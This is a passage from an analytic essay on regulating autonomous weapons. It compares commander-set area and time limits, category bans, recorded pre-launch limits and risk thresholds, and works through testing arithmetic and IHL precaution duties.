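The best argument for letting commanders set the limit on area is that, unlike diplomats in Geneva, they can find out whether there is a fishing fleet or a market nearby. They may also need to change the limit when the enemy moves. If the limits are public, an enemy can plan around them, for example by moving launchers beyond the area a weapon is allowed to search.

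But commanders also have strong reasons to set limits too loosely. They see when a missile launcher gets away, but may never learn that a munition destroyed a tractor instead. They seldom know the false attack rate, and their own soldiers may die if the weapon misses its target. A fixed rule can prevent this because the commander has no authority to relax it. It also makes violations easier to prove. A prosecutor can show much more easily that a weapon operated for two hours under a one-hour limit than that its commander's judgement was unreasonable.

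Rules about categories avoid some of the problems with numerical limits. A ban on weapons that change their own target profile after launch would mean the same at sea and in a town. So would a rule restricting targets to military objects, although it would sometimes protect lorries that the law allows an army to attack. For area and time, a treaty could require each commander to record a limit and the reasons for it before launch. The limit would then be set by someone who knows the place, and investigators could compare the record with what the weapon did.

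### Setting a threshold of acceptable risk

The rule in the last column of the table limits risk rather than area. The 2023 directive suggests a similar approach. It makes "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" a research priority for the Pentagon, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. It doesn't specify an acceptable level or whether one threshold should cover every weapon.

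With a threshold, testers could work out how much evidence they need. To keep the chance of a false attack below 1% over an area *A*, the false attack rate must be no more than about 0.01/*A*. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would require searching an area of about 3 ÷ (0.01/*A*), or 300 × *A*, without a false attack. For an operating area of 10 square km, that is 3,000 square km, which a munition that searches 60 square km an hour would cover in 50 hours. That is practical. For the 160 square km that LOCAAS could search, the same test would take 800 hours.

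Because such tests count only for similar ground and the same software, a threshold would favour weapons that armies use in a few familiar settings and seldom update. Unlike a fixed area limit, a threshold would also reward designers for reducing false attacks, because a better weapon could search a larger area under the same rule.

A limit on the risk of each flight is not enough if an army makes many flights. If each flight has a 1% chance of a false attack, 1,000 flights would produce about ten false attacks, and 100,000 would produce about 1,000. A rule could instead limit the expected total for a whole campaign, but commanders would have to divide the permitted risk among their units, and a unit that flew late in the campaign might have none left.

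The rule would also have to account for how much harm each mistake does. A false attack on an abandoned lorry and one on a full bus each count once in the table. Regulators could limit expected civilian deaths instead, but they would need to know how many people are usually in the vehicles a weapon might mistake for targets and how many bystanders its warhead might hit.

Armies may also come to treat any risk below a threshold as permitted. IHL requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, even when the risk is already low. If a commander could cut the chance of a false attack from 0.9% to 0.1% by waiting ten minutes for a school bus to leave, a 1% threshold would not justify launching at once. A threshold makes more sense as a maximum, with the ordinary duties still applying below it.

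Choosing the maximum acceptable risk would be harder than calculating the risk. A navy defending a ship with 300 people on board might accept a 1% risk of hitting a stray aircraft, while an airline whose planes fly nearby would want the risk to be closer to one in a billion.
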